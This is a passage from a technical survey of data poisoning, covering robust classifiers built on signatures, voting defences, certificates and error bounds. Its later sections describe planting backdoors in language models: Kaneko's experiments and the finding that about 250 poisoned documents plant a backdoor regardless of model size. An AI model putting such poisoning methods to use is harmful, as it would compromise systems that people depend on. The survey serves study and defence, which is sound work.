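The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and raises an alarm otherwise. The attacker wins if an altered instance receives a wrong label without an alarm.

An attacker that makes fewer changes than the code can correct can't alter the decoded key. It then needs a valid signature on the altered x under that key. An efficient attacker can't produce one, so its success probability is at most α plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computation can find b damaging changes to x and search all possible signatures for a valid one. The total number of changes is then at most b plus the length of the signature.

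As a made-up example, suppose h errs on 1% of instances, and changing five bits makes it err 90% of the time. The signature has 256 bits, the encoded key has 100,000 bits, and the code can correct 5,000 of the key's bits. An efficient attacker who changes up to 5,000 bits still succeeds only about 1% of the time, while an unlimited attacker succeeds at least 90% of the time with at most 261 changes.

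Using one key pair for all instances would be simpler, but the learner would then need the public key in addition to its examples, and only someone with the private key could sample instances. Using a fresh key pair for each instance solves both problems but makes the code necessary, because an attacker could otherwise replace a short public key with its own.

Signature schemes exist if one-way functions do. Garg and colleagues also need signatures much shorter than the encoded key, with length polynomial in log n, so they assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

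Some systems, such as those that read traffic signs, can't refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues give another construction for this case, in which the classifier always outputs 0 or 1. Each instance contains an encoded message, an encoded public key and n copies of one signature. The correct label is 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if not, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. The attacker can't turn a 1 into a 0, because damaging all n copies would exceed its budget. It can turn a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature, which an efficient attacker can almost never do. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge a single copy and make the classifier wrong on every instance labelled 0, which is half of all instances.

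Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that efficient evasion attacks succeed with on the order of √n changes when the n parts of an instance are independent. Their result does not apply to either construction, because a valid signature depends on the message and so the parts are not independent. Both constructions are artificial, however, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether hardness can protect classifiers for natural problems such as recognising images.

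### The hardness that such protection requires

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose efficient attackers succeed against a learner's hypotheses with probability at most α, and unlimited attackers with the same budget succeed with probability at least β, where β exceeds α by at least the inverse of a polynomial. If one can also efficiently sample instances and check the distance between them, then one can efficiently generate Boolean formulas that almost always have a solution, but for which no efficient algorithm finds a solution with more than negligible probability.

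The proof turns attacks into puzzles by training the learner, drawing a test instance x, and writing a Boolean formula whose solutions are the instances within the budget of x that the hypothesis mislabels. A solution exists with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most α. To widen this gap, the proof combines many such formulas into one puzzle that requires solutions to a fraction (α + β)/2 of them. Nearly all of these combined puzzles are solvable, but an efficient algorithm fails on a noticeable share. Requiring solutions to many combined puzzles at once makes its success probability negligible.

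The gap between the two kinds of attacker thus requires hard-on-average problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions one can check efficiently. If P equalled NP, one could also find these solutions efficiently, and the gap would vanish.

The same is true of offline poisoning when the learner and the concept both run in polynomial time. An attacker can check a proposed poisoned training set by counting its changes, training on it and testing the result. If P equalled NP, an efficient attacker could therefore find the nearest bad training set, and the learner with the secret preimage would lose its advantage.

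The converse doesn't produce a one-way function because the formulas in this proof come without solutions, whereas someone who computes F(s) from a random s already has a solution to the resulting puzzle. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness implies one-way functions or other useful cryptographic tools.

Both results compare efficient attackers with unlimited ones. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) compare attackers and defenders with different finite amounts of computation at test time. They prove that for every classification task that is easy enough to learn, at least one side can win if it has roughly the square of its opponent's resources: either one attack fools every defender with the smaller resources, using questions they can't distinguish from natural ones, or one defence withstands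 every attacker with the smaller resources. For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, this guarantee can fail when the gap is just below quadratic. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also construct tasks on which a defender who computes more after seeing the question withstands attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training compute.

### Hardness for the learner

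Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) asked whether classifiers are vulnerable at test time because robust ones are too hard to find. As Mahloujifar and Mahmoody describe the result, polynomially many examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier, if one exists, for a broad range of problems. But an efficient learner may not be able to find it. Bubeck and co-authors proved this for statistical query learners, which receive estimated averages over the data instead of individual examples.

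This kind of hardness helps an attacker, because the learner must accept a weaker hypothesis. But in the signature constructions, the attacker faces the hard problem. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody also ask whether the attacker's task is hard. Their poisoning theorem covers only polynomial-time learners, so it leaves open how much better a learner with more computing time could do.

Both kinds of hardness can occur in one problem. Garg and colleagues apply their signature construction to a task in which unlimited attackers can almost always fool the hypotheses that any efficient learner produces. Unlimited attackers can still do this in the resulting task, but it also has a classifier that efficient attackers can't fool beyond its ordinary error rate.

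### Backdoors that enter through the labels

Hardness of learning can be an obstacle for the attacker in a backdoor attack, because the attacker has to use poisoned data to teach the model a secret rule that marks certain inputs as triggers. The model gives the attacker's chosen output on triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. If nobody else could work out the rule, a defender could block individual triggers, but the attacker could always make new ones.

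Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that poisoning can't hide a rule in this way. The argument depends on three definitions:

- An installation is poisoning-based if V influences training only through the labels of the examples. The training inputs must come from the same distribution on which the attacker will later use the backdoor.
- An installation succeeds if the backdoor fires on all but a small fraction of triggers and on only a small fraction of other inputs.
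- A backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry if an efficient attacker can install it with polynomially many examples, but every efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples has only a negligible chance of reconstructing V approximately.

Kaneko's main lemma is that a procedure for installing a backdoor with trigger rule V can also be used to learn V. Suppose a training procedure receives inputs labelled by V and produces a model with a working backdoor. We can then predict V on a new input by running the model and checking whether the backdoor fires. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 5% of other inputs, these predictions are wrong at most 5% of the time. The training procedure and this test together form an efficient learner for V.

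A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and obtain an equally good copy of the rule, so there can be no cryptographic asymmetry between attacker and defender. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, then no efficient poisoning-based procedure can install it.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the model needs the key in its prompt, a defender who can inspect the system can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

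Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The rule compared a secret weighted sum of a sequence of 16 numbers with a cutoff. When the weights picked out a single secret position, attackers' models trained on 10,000 poisoned triggers classified 86–94% of new inputs correctly. Defenders with the same amount of data reached 85–93%. When all 16 weights were random, both stayed near chance (50%), although the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning fails to learn the random-weight rule.

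In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if an input contained every one of the secret strings, of which there were up to ten. When both had exact labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and label them by the model's behaviour. This defender needed more data as the number of strings grew, and with ten strings most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

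The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative labelled triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a trigger and removing the behaviour.

Recognising triggers is easier than making them. A defender who has the model and has seen one trigger knows what the malicious output looks like, and can test any other input by running the model. Producing a new trigger may still be infeasible. With ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, anyone can compute the public key from a few signed messages, so a rule that accepts exactly the messages signed with the matching private key is learnable. Only the holder of that private key can make new triggers. The lemma doesn't rule out such a backdoor, though ordinary fine-tuning might not be able to install it.

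Rules can also get into a model in other ways. According to Kaneko, earlier researchers hid cryptographic backdoors in the random choices made during training or wrote them directly into a model's weights. Similarly, the designer in the one-way-function example puts the secret target into the learner's program.

The theorem also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised for its secret rule and that differ from the inputs on which the backdoor later operates. This matters for plausible attacks, because an attacker limited to correct labels can influence the learner only through its choice of examples. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness in this way, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

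## Learners that withstand attacks on a chosen test point

An attacker can force an error on a chosen test point using on the order of √m changes if the learner is deterministic and already errs on that point reasonably often. A learner can avoid this by erring so rarely on most test points that an attacker has little error to amplify, or by making its answer partly random.

### A vote among small groups

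Suppose a learner splits 10,000 examples by position into 400 groups of 25. It trains one classifier on each group and labels a test point x by majority vote, with a tie counting as an error. Each classifier mislabels x with probability 0.2, independently of the others because the groups share no examples.

On honest data, about 80 of the 400 classifiers err, with a standard deviation of 8. The vote fails only if at least 200 err. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is below e^(−2·400·0.3²) = e^(−72), and the exact value is about 10^(−40).

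Each change to the data affects only one classifier. In the worst case, a single change is always enough to make a classifier err. An attacker with √m = 100 changes then succeeds only if at least 100 classifiers err on honest data, which happens in about 0.9% of runs. With 120 changes, the attacker succeeds in about half of all runs, and with 140, in more than 99%.

If the training set grows and the groups stay the same size, the number of changes the vote can absorb grows in proportion to m, staying at roughly 1.2% of the data. This is consistent with the general upper bound of √(m·ln(1/μ)/2) changes, which also grows in proportion to m because the initial error μ shrinks exponentially as voters are added. For 10,000 examples the bound is about 680 changes, well above the 120 that are enough here.

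This protection does not depend on computational hardness. An attacker who relies on simulated training runs would never see the vote fail, but one who knows about the groups can attack them one at a time.

Voting reduces accuracy, because each classifier learns from very little data. Suppose the classifiers are threshold learners and the true threshold is 1/2. A classifier trained on a group of 25 examples mislabels 0.562 with probability 0.2, as in the example. But it mislabels every point between 0.5 and about 0.527 more than half the time, so the vote nearly always gets these points wrong. The vote's risk is about 2.7%, compared with 0.01% for one threshold learner trained on all 10,000 examples. The single learner is also harder to attack at 0.562, where an attacker must change about 620 examples instead of 120. However, voting protects any classifier, even a fragile one, as long as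 it is usually right after training on a small group.

### Certificates from the vote count

The margin of a vote also shows how many changes the prediction can survive. If 320 classifiers vote for a label and 80 vote against it, an attacker must flip at least 120 votes to produce a tie, so 119 changes cannot alter the prediction. This certificate requires no assumptions about the data or the classifiers' error rates.

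Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea to protect neural networks against attackers who insert or delete training examples. Their method assigns each example to a group by a hash function, a fixed rule that computes a group number from the example's content. An insertion or deletion then affects only one group. A replacement counts as one deletion and one insertion, so it may affect two. If examples were grouped by position instead, deleting the first one would shift all the others and could change every group.

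On MNIST's handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it certified at least half against only nine. Photographs are harder to classify than digits, so each classifier needs more training images to be accurate, and fewer groups are left to vote.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this trade-off is unavoidable. According to their conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict a test point accurately, then no learner with N examples can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. A vote among classifiers, each trained on its own group of about n examples, comes within a constant factor of that limit. In the example above, N/n is 400 and the vote tolerates about 120 changes. The conjecture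 implies that the best way to improve such a defence is to find classifiers that learn from fewer examples.

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a model without splitting its data. They keep an interval for each of the model's parameters during training, and at every step they widen it to cover each value that a permitted attack could have produced, including through poisoning at earlier steps. If every parameter setting within the final intervals gives x the same label, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The method requires no change to the model or its training unless attackers can insert arbitrary examples, in which case each example's influence on a step must be capped. The intervals can become much too wide, because the method bounds each parameter separately and assumes the worst poisoned examples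 for each, although no single set of examples is likely to be the worst for all parameters.

### Why these guarantees don't contradict the √m attacks

A certificate applies to one prediction and can be zero. Guaranteeing that most predictions are safe also requires showing that the votes usually have a clear winner. Gao and colleagues proved this for every PAC-learnable class, provided that the attacker's budget b is a vanishing fraction of m. For example, if each group has about √(m/b) examples, then the groups get larger as m/b grows, so the classifiers become more accurate. The fraction of groups the attacker can reach, √(b/m), also tends to zero. With a million examples and 1,000 changes, there are about 31,600 groups of 32 examples, and the attacker can spoil at most 3.2% of them.

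This guarantee covers budgets of order √m, the same order at which attacks force an error in the negative theorems. The results are compatible because the guarantee averages over test points, so a learner may still fail completely on a few of them.

An example is the memorising learner, which labels its rare instance r correctly only if r occurs in the training data. Trained on all 10,000 examples, it mislabels r in about 14% of runs. A group of 25 examples contains r only 0.5% of the time, so a vote among 400 such groups almost always mislabels r, even without an attack. Voting still satisfies the guarantee, because r is rarely the test point and the average error is therefore only 0.02%.

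To withstand an unlimited attacker, a deterministic learner must already have a very low error rate on almost every test point before the attack. By Talagrand's inequality, an unlimited attacker who can change b of the m training examples succeeds at least half the time on any test point whose initial error, the probability of error without an attack, is at least 2e^(−b²/m). For 10,000 examples and 300 changes, this threshold is about 0.025%. If the learner's average error under targeted attack is at most 1%, points above the threshold can have a total probability of at most 2%, since each contributes at least half its probability to the average. On at least 98% of test points, the learner must therefore err in fewer than 1 in 4,000 honest runs. A small average error without an attack does not ensure this, because a learner might err on every point 1% of the time. Voting helps because it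 turns moderate error rates into very small ones on most points, and into near-certain errors on the few points where most classifiers are wrong.

### Learners that use chance

The general theorems require a deterministic learner, because no attack can increase the error of a learner that errs at random regardless of its data. Randomness can also protect a learner that does use its data. Suppose the learner with 400 groups picks one classifier at random and uses its answer instead of holding a vote. Its error on x without an attack is 20%. If a deterministic learner had this initial error, an unlimited attacker could make it err with certainty using at most 90 changes on average. Here, even 100 changes can spoil only a quarter of the classifiers, so the error rises to at most 45%. Raising the error to 99% would take about 316 changes.

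A simple randomised defence is to train on a small random part of the data. Gao and colleagues prove that a random sample of √(m/b) examples is enough to protect any PAC learner with a budget that is a vanishing fraction of m. The chance that the sample contains even one poisoned example is at most

√(m/b) · b/m = √(b/m),

which is about 3.2% for a million examples and 1,000 changes. The learner then trains on only 32 examples, so the price is again accuracy. Unlike a vote, the method outputs an ordinary hypothesis from the class, but it provides no certificates.

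Both random methods fail if the attacker knows the learner's random choices in advance. An attacker who knows which of the 400 classifiers will answer needs to make at most one change, and 0.8 changes on average. Drawing the random numbers after the attack prevents this, but the attacker may be able to predict them or read them from a public program.

Chornomaz and colleagues found that a learner can be redesigned so that this knowledge doesn't improve the attacker's chance of success. The new learner uses a single random number to turn the original learner's probability of giving each label into a decision. In the example, it draws a number s between 0 and 1 and labels x positive if the share of positive votes is at least s. If x is negative and 20% of the classifiers err, the new learner errs when s is at most 0.2. An attacker with 100 changes can raise the share of wrong votes to 45%,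 so the attack succeeds exactly when s is at most 0.45. An attacker who knows s can tell whether an attack is worthwhile, but is no more likely to succeed.

For each fixed s the new learner is deterministic, so the √m theorems apply to it. The attacks from those theorems do little damage because, for most values of s, the learner errs on x either almost always or almost never. This is because the share of wrong votes varies by only about two percentage points between honest training sets.

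### The best possible error when the class contains the true concept

If an attacker can change a constant fraction η of the data, the learner's error no longer tends to zero as the training set grows. Hanneke and colleagues showed that when the class contains the true concept, the best achievable average targeted error is of order d·η, where d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of instances that its concepts can label in every possible way. Thresholds, for example, have VC dimension 1 because they can give any single number either label but can't label a smaller number positive and a larger one negative.

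A vote achieves this rate. The learner splits the data into about 7ηm groups of 1/(7η) examples each. The attacker can spoil at most one group in seven, so the vote fails only if at least 5/14 of the groups would have erred on honest data. With k examples, the best learners have an average error of at most about d/k, which is 7dη for groups of this size. By Markov's inequality, the probability that 5/14 or more of the groups err on a random test point is at most

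(14/5) · 7dη ≈ 20dη.

This is 2% for thresholds when the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. The learner is deterministic, and the guarantee also covers false labels.

To see why no learner can do much better, take d instances that the class can label in every possible way. Give d − 1 of them probability η/2 each and the last one the rest. The test point is one of the rare instances with probability (d − 1)η/2. In that case, it makes up about η/2 of the training data, so the attacker can usually replace every copy of it. The labels of the other instances provide no information about the missing one, so the learner can only guess and is wrong half the time.

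An attacker who didn't know the test point would have to erase all the rare instances at once, which would take about d times the budget, so targeted attacks are more dangerous for complex classes. Against an untargeted attacker, empirical risk minimisation keeps the risk to about 2η for any d, given enough data.

A majority vote often falls outside the class its classifiers come from. For instance, a vote among linear classifiers can have a boundary with many corners, which is harder to interpret than a single line. Hanneke and colleagues also give a learner that always outputs one linear classifier, chosen to agree with the vote wherever the majority is large enough. Its error is at most of order d³η, but they left open whether the cube is necessary.

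### The best possible error when no hypothesis is perfect

In many problems even the best hypothesis in the class sometimes errs. Let OPT be its risk. The simplest case has one instance, whose label is a coin toss that is positive with unknown probability p. The learner sees m tosses and predicts another one. The attacker sees all m + 1 tosses and may change some of the first m. Without an attack, the learner can get its error close to OPT, which is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

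A deterministic learner does very badly here. If it always gives the same prediction, it is always wrong about a coin that always shows the other side. Otherwise, its prediction changes from usually negative to usually positive as p rises from 0 to 1, so at some p the two predictions are equally likely. At that p, by concentration of measure, changing on the order of √m tosses is enough to produce either prediction from nearly every sequence, so the attacker can almost always force the wrong one. For example, a learner that predicts the majority result of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin has an error of 50% without an attack and about 99% against an attacker who can change 117 tosses.

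This is the √m attack applied where frequent errors are unavoidable. It forces every deterministic learner to have an error of at least about 2·OPT for some coin. Hanneke and colleagues also give a deterministic learner with an error of at most C·OPT plus a term of order dη, for some constant C, but this bound is weak when OPT is large.

Randomised learners can do much better. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that they can keep their error within order √(dη) of OPT, up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can improve on this rate. Their learner picks a hypothesis at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes the hypothesis makes on the training data. A few poisoned examples therefore shift the probabilities only slightly. The same idea underlies differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a published result.

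A simpler rule for the coin shows where the square root comes from. The learner predicts "positive" with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of positive tosses goes from 1/2 − w to 1/2 + w. The attacker can shift that share by η, which changes the prediction with probability at most η/(2w). A larger w limits the attack more, but it also makes the learner guess when the coin has a clear bias. With plenty of data, this guessing adds at most w/4 to the error. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at w = √(2η), where the excess error is at most √(η/2). If the attacker controls 1% of the tosses, that is about 7 percentage points, compared with nearly 50 for the majority rule.

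The lower bound follows from a similar trade-off. Any learner with a small excess error on honest data must switch from mostly negative to mostly positive predictions as p moves from 1/2 − √η to 1/2 + √η. Somewhere in this range, a shift of order η in p must therefore change the prediction with probability of order √η. The attacker picks a coin with this value of p and shifts its tosses in the harmful direction after seeing the test toss. With d coins instead of one, the attacker can direct all its corruptions at the coin being tested. That coin supplies 1/d of the data, so the attacker controls a share dη of its tosses, and the excess error becomes √(dη).

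| | Deterministic learner | Randomised learner |
|---|---|---|
| The class contains the true concept | Order dη | Order dη |
| No hypothesis is perfect | Close to 1 for some distributions, even if η is only of order 1/√m | OPT + order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors |

The rates for randomised learners hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers. More data doesn't remove the excess error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is a single distribution on which this error persists at infinitely many sample sizes.

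### Certifying that a prediction is correct

A stable prediction may still be wrong. A learner that labels everything negative can truthfully certify each prediction as stable against any attack budget, because it ignores its data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, therefore introduced a stronger certificate. A robustly-reliable learner outputs a label and a level η. The label must be correct if the class contains the true concept and the attacker has changed at most a fraction η of the data.

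Such a learner considers every hypothesis in the class that makes at most ηm mistakes on the data it received. The true concept is one of them, because it can disagree only with examples that the attacker changed. If all these hypotheses give x the same label, that label must be correct. If two of them disagree on x, either could be the true concept, and no learner can certify a label at this level.

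Suppose a threshold learner has 100 examples and wants certificates against two changes, including false labels. The thresholds that make at most two mistakes lie between the third-largest negative example and the third-smallest positive one. On honest data this interval has an average length of about 6%, so the learner can certify the instances outside it, about 94% of the total. An attacker who makes two changes can't make the learner certify a wrong label, but can widen the interval so that fewer instances are certified. The widened interval still contains only thresholds that make at most four mistakes on the honest data, so on average at least 90% of instances remain certified.

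The method requires a hypothesis class that contains the true concept. Balcan and colleagues extend it to classes that don't. In that setting, an attacker can cause a certified error only on points that every low-error hypothesis gets wrong.

If a very flexible class contains two hypotheses that fit the data perfectly but disagree on x, the learner must abstain. For large neural networks, this might happen at almost every test point. Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, address this problem by measuring how complex, or unnatural, each hypothesis is. For a given number of poisoned examples, their learner outputs a label and two complexity levels. The lower level is the complexity of a hypothesis that supports the label. The upper level is the lowest complexity at which some hypothesis could support a different label. The label is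 correct if the true concept is less complex than the upper level.

On a line, for example, complexity can be the number of switches between positive and negative regions. Suppose all training examples below 1/2 are negative, all those above are positive, and none are poisoned. The test point 0.8 is surrounded by positive examples, so a concept that fits the examples needs only one switch to label it positive but three to label it negative. The learner outputs "positive" with levels 1 and 3, and the label is correct unless the true concept switches at least three times. In the gap around 1/2 between the last negative and the first positive example, one switch is enough for either label, so the learner abstains. The user has to judge which concepts are too complex to be plausible.

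Certificates of correctness can also require a lot of computation. To find the largest number of changes that a label can withstand, the learner must find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes among those that give x a different label. If that hypothesis makes k mistakes, the label is safe against k − 1 changes. In general this means retraining for each test point. For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works for a broad family of distributions, but only against the weaker attacker of Valiant's malicious noise. Blum and Saless show that for some simple classes, updating an earlier solution is much faster than retraining from scratch.

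### How few label changes can flip a linear classifier

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study this number k for linear classifiers and real data. They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test point the label they want. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm computes it exactly in every case.

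Their program therefore computes two bounds. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the test point with the wanted label to the data, trains a linear classifier and counts the original examples that this classifier mislabels. Changing those examples' labels is enough for the attack to succeed. For the lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, solves the problem exactly for each and adds up the results. This sum is never too high, because a classifier that works for the whole data set must also work for each part.

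The team tested the program on 15 data sets with 1,335 to 80,136 training examples. The average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, changing two of 1,404 labels made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. For 11 of the 15 data sets, the average lower bound was below one label change, so their true robustness could lie almost anywhere below the upper bound.

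High values are also hard to interpret. If no linear classifier fits the honest data well, the count includes labels that must be changed just to make the data fit, which have nothing to do with the test point. Low values can mislead in the other direction, because the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, even if training doesn't find it. When the team changed the labels and trained a new classifier, it gave the attacker's intended answer nearly every time on some data sets but only 17% of the time on the handwritten digits, so an attacker would often have to change more labels than the upper bound suggests.

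### Which images are hard to attack

Researchers usually measure a neural network's vulnerability by running known attacks on randomly chosen test images and reporting the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this average hides large differences. They attacked image classifiers trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The attacker could make changes too small for a person to notice to 1% of these images, but could not change their labels. An attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the target image a particular wrong label.

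For 100 images of planes, the attacks' average success rate was about 79%. But the attacks succeeded in all eight trials for about 59% of the combinations of image and wrong label, and in fewer than 40% of the trials for 17% of the combinations.

To predict which images are hard to attack, the team trained 100 models on clean data and scored each test image by how often the models labeled it correctly across all 40 passes through the data. They then ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in each class. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-scoring images and 93.83% on the low-scoring ones.

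This fits the theory, in which an attack amplifies errors that occur even without it. The score is close to one minus the initial error, although the variation here comes from the networks' random starting weights and the stage of training rather than from newly drawn training sets. The budget of 500 images is also of order √m, since it is a little over twice √50,000. But the theory doesn't apply directly, because these attackers could only make small changes to existing images.

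A model's confidence at the end of training could not replace the score. In one comparison of plane images, final confidence was above 99.8% for both groups, but attacks succeeded in 47% of cases in one group and 91% in the other. The difference appeared only in how steadily the models had classified the images during training.

For classes that are easy to attack, the score became more informative when the attacker had a smaller budget. An attacker who altered 1% of the data almost always succeeded on images of dogs, whether their scores were high or low. With 0.1%, or 50 images, the success rate was 26% for high-scoring dog images and 66% for low-scoring ones.

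These comparisons use the extremes of each class. In a random sample of 200 images from one class, the correlation between score and attack success was only −0.14 for the main attack and −0.51 for another. The score also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each, and where the main attack was sometimes more successful on high-scoring images than on low-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had too little data per class to learn steadily. The score can therefore help a defender decide which images to check first, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an image is safe.

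### Poisoned documents in language models

Experiments on language models suggest that some attacks need far fewer than √m changes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They needed about 250 poisoned documents in the training data to plant a backdoor, and this number stayed nearly constant even though the largest data set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. They observed the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training.

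The chosen-instance definition doesn't cover these attackers, who also insert a trigger into the test input. A rare trigger may make their task easier, because hardly any clean examples then contradict the poisoned ones. This would explain why adding clean data made so little difference. The results are consistent with the √m theorems, which give only upper bounds on robustness.

The experiments also show that protecting such models by voting would be hard. To withstand 250 poisoned documents that all land in different groups, even a unanimous vote needs at least 501 models. If these models split the largest data set in the study, each would train on about half a billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the study's smallest model received.
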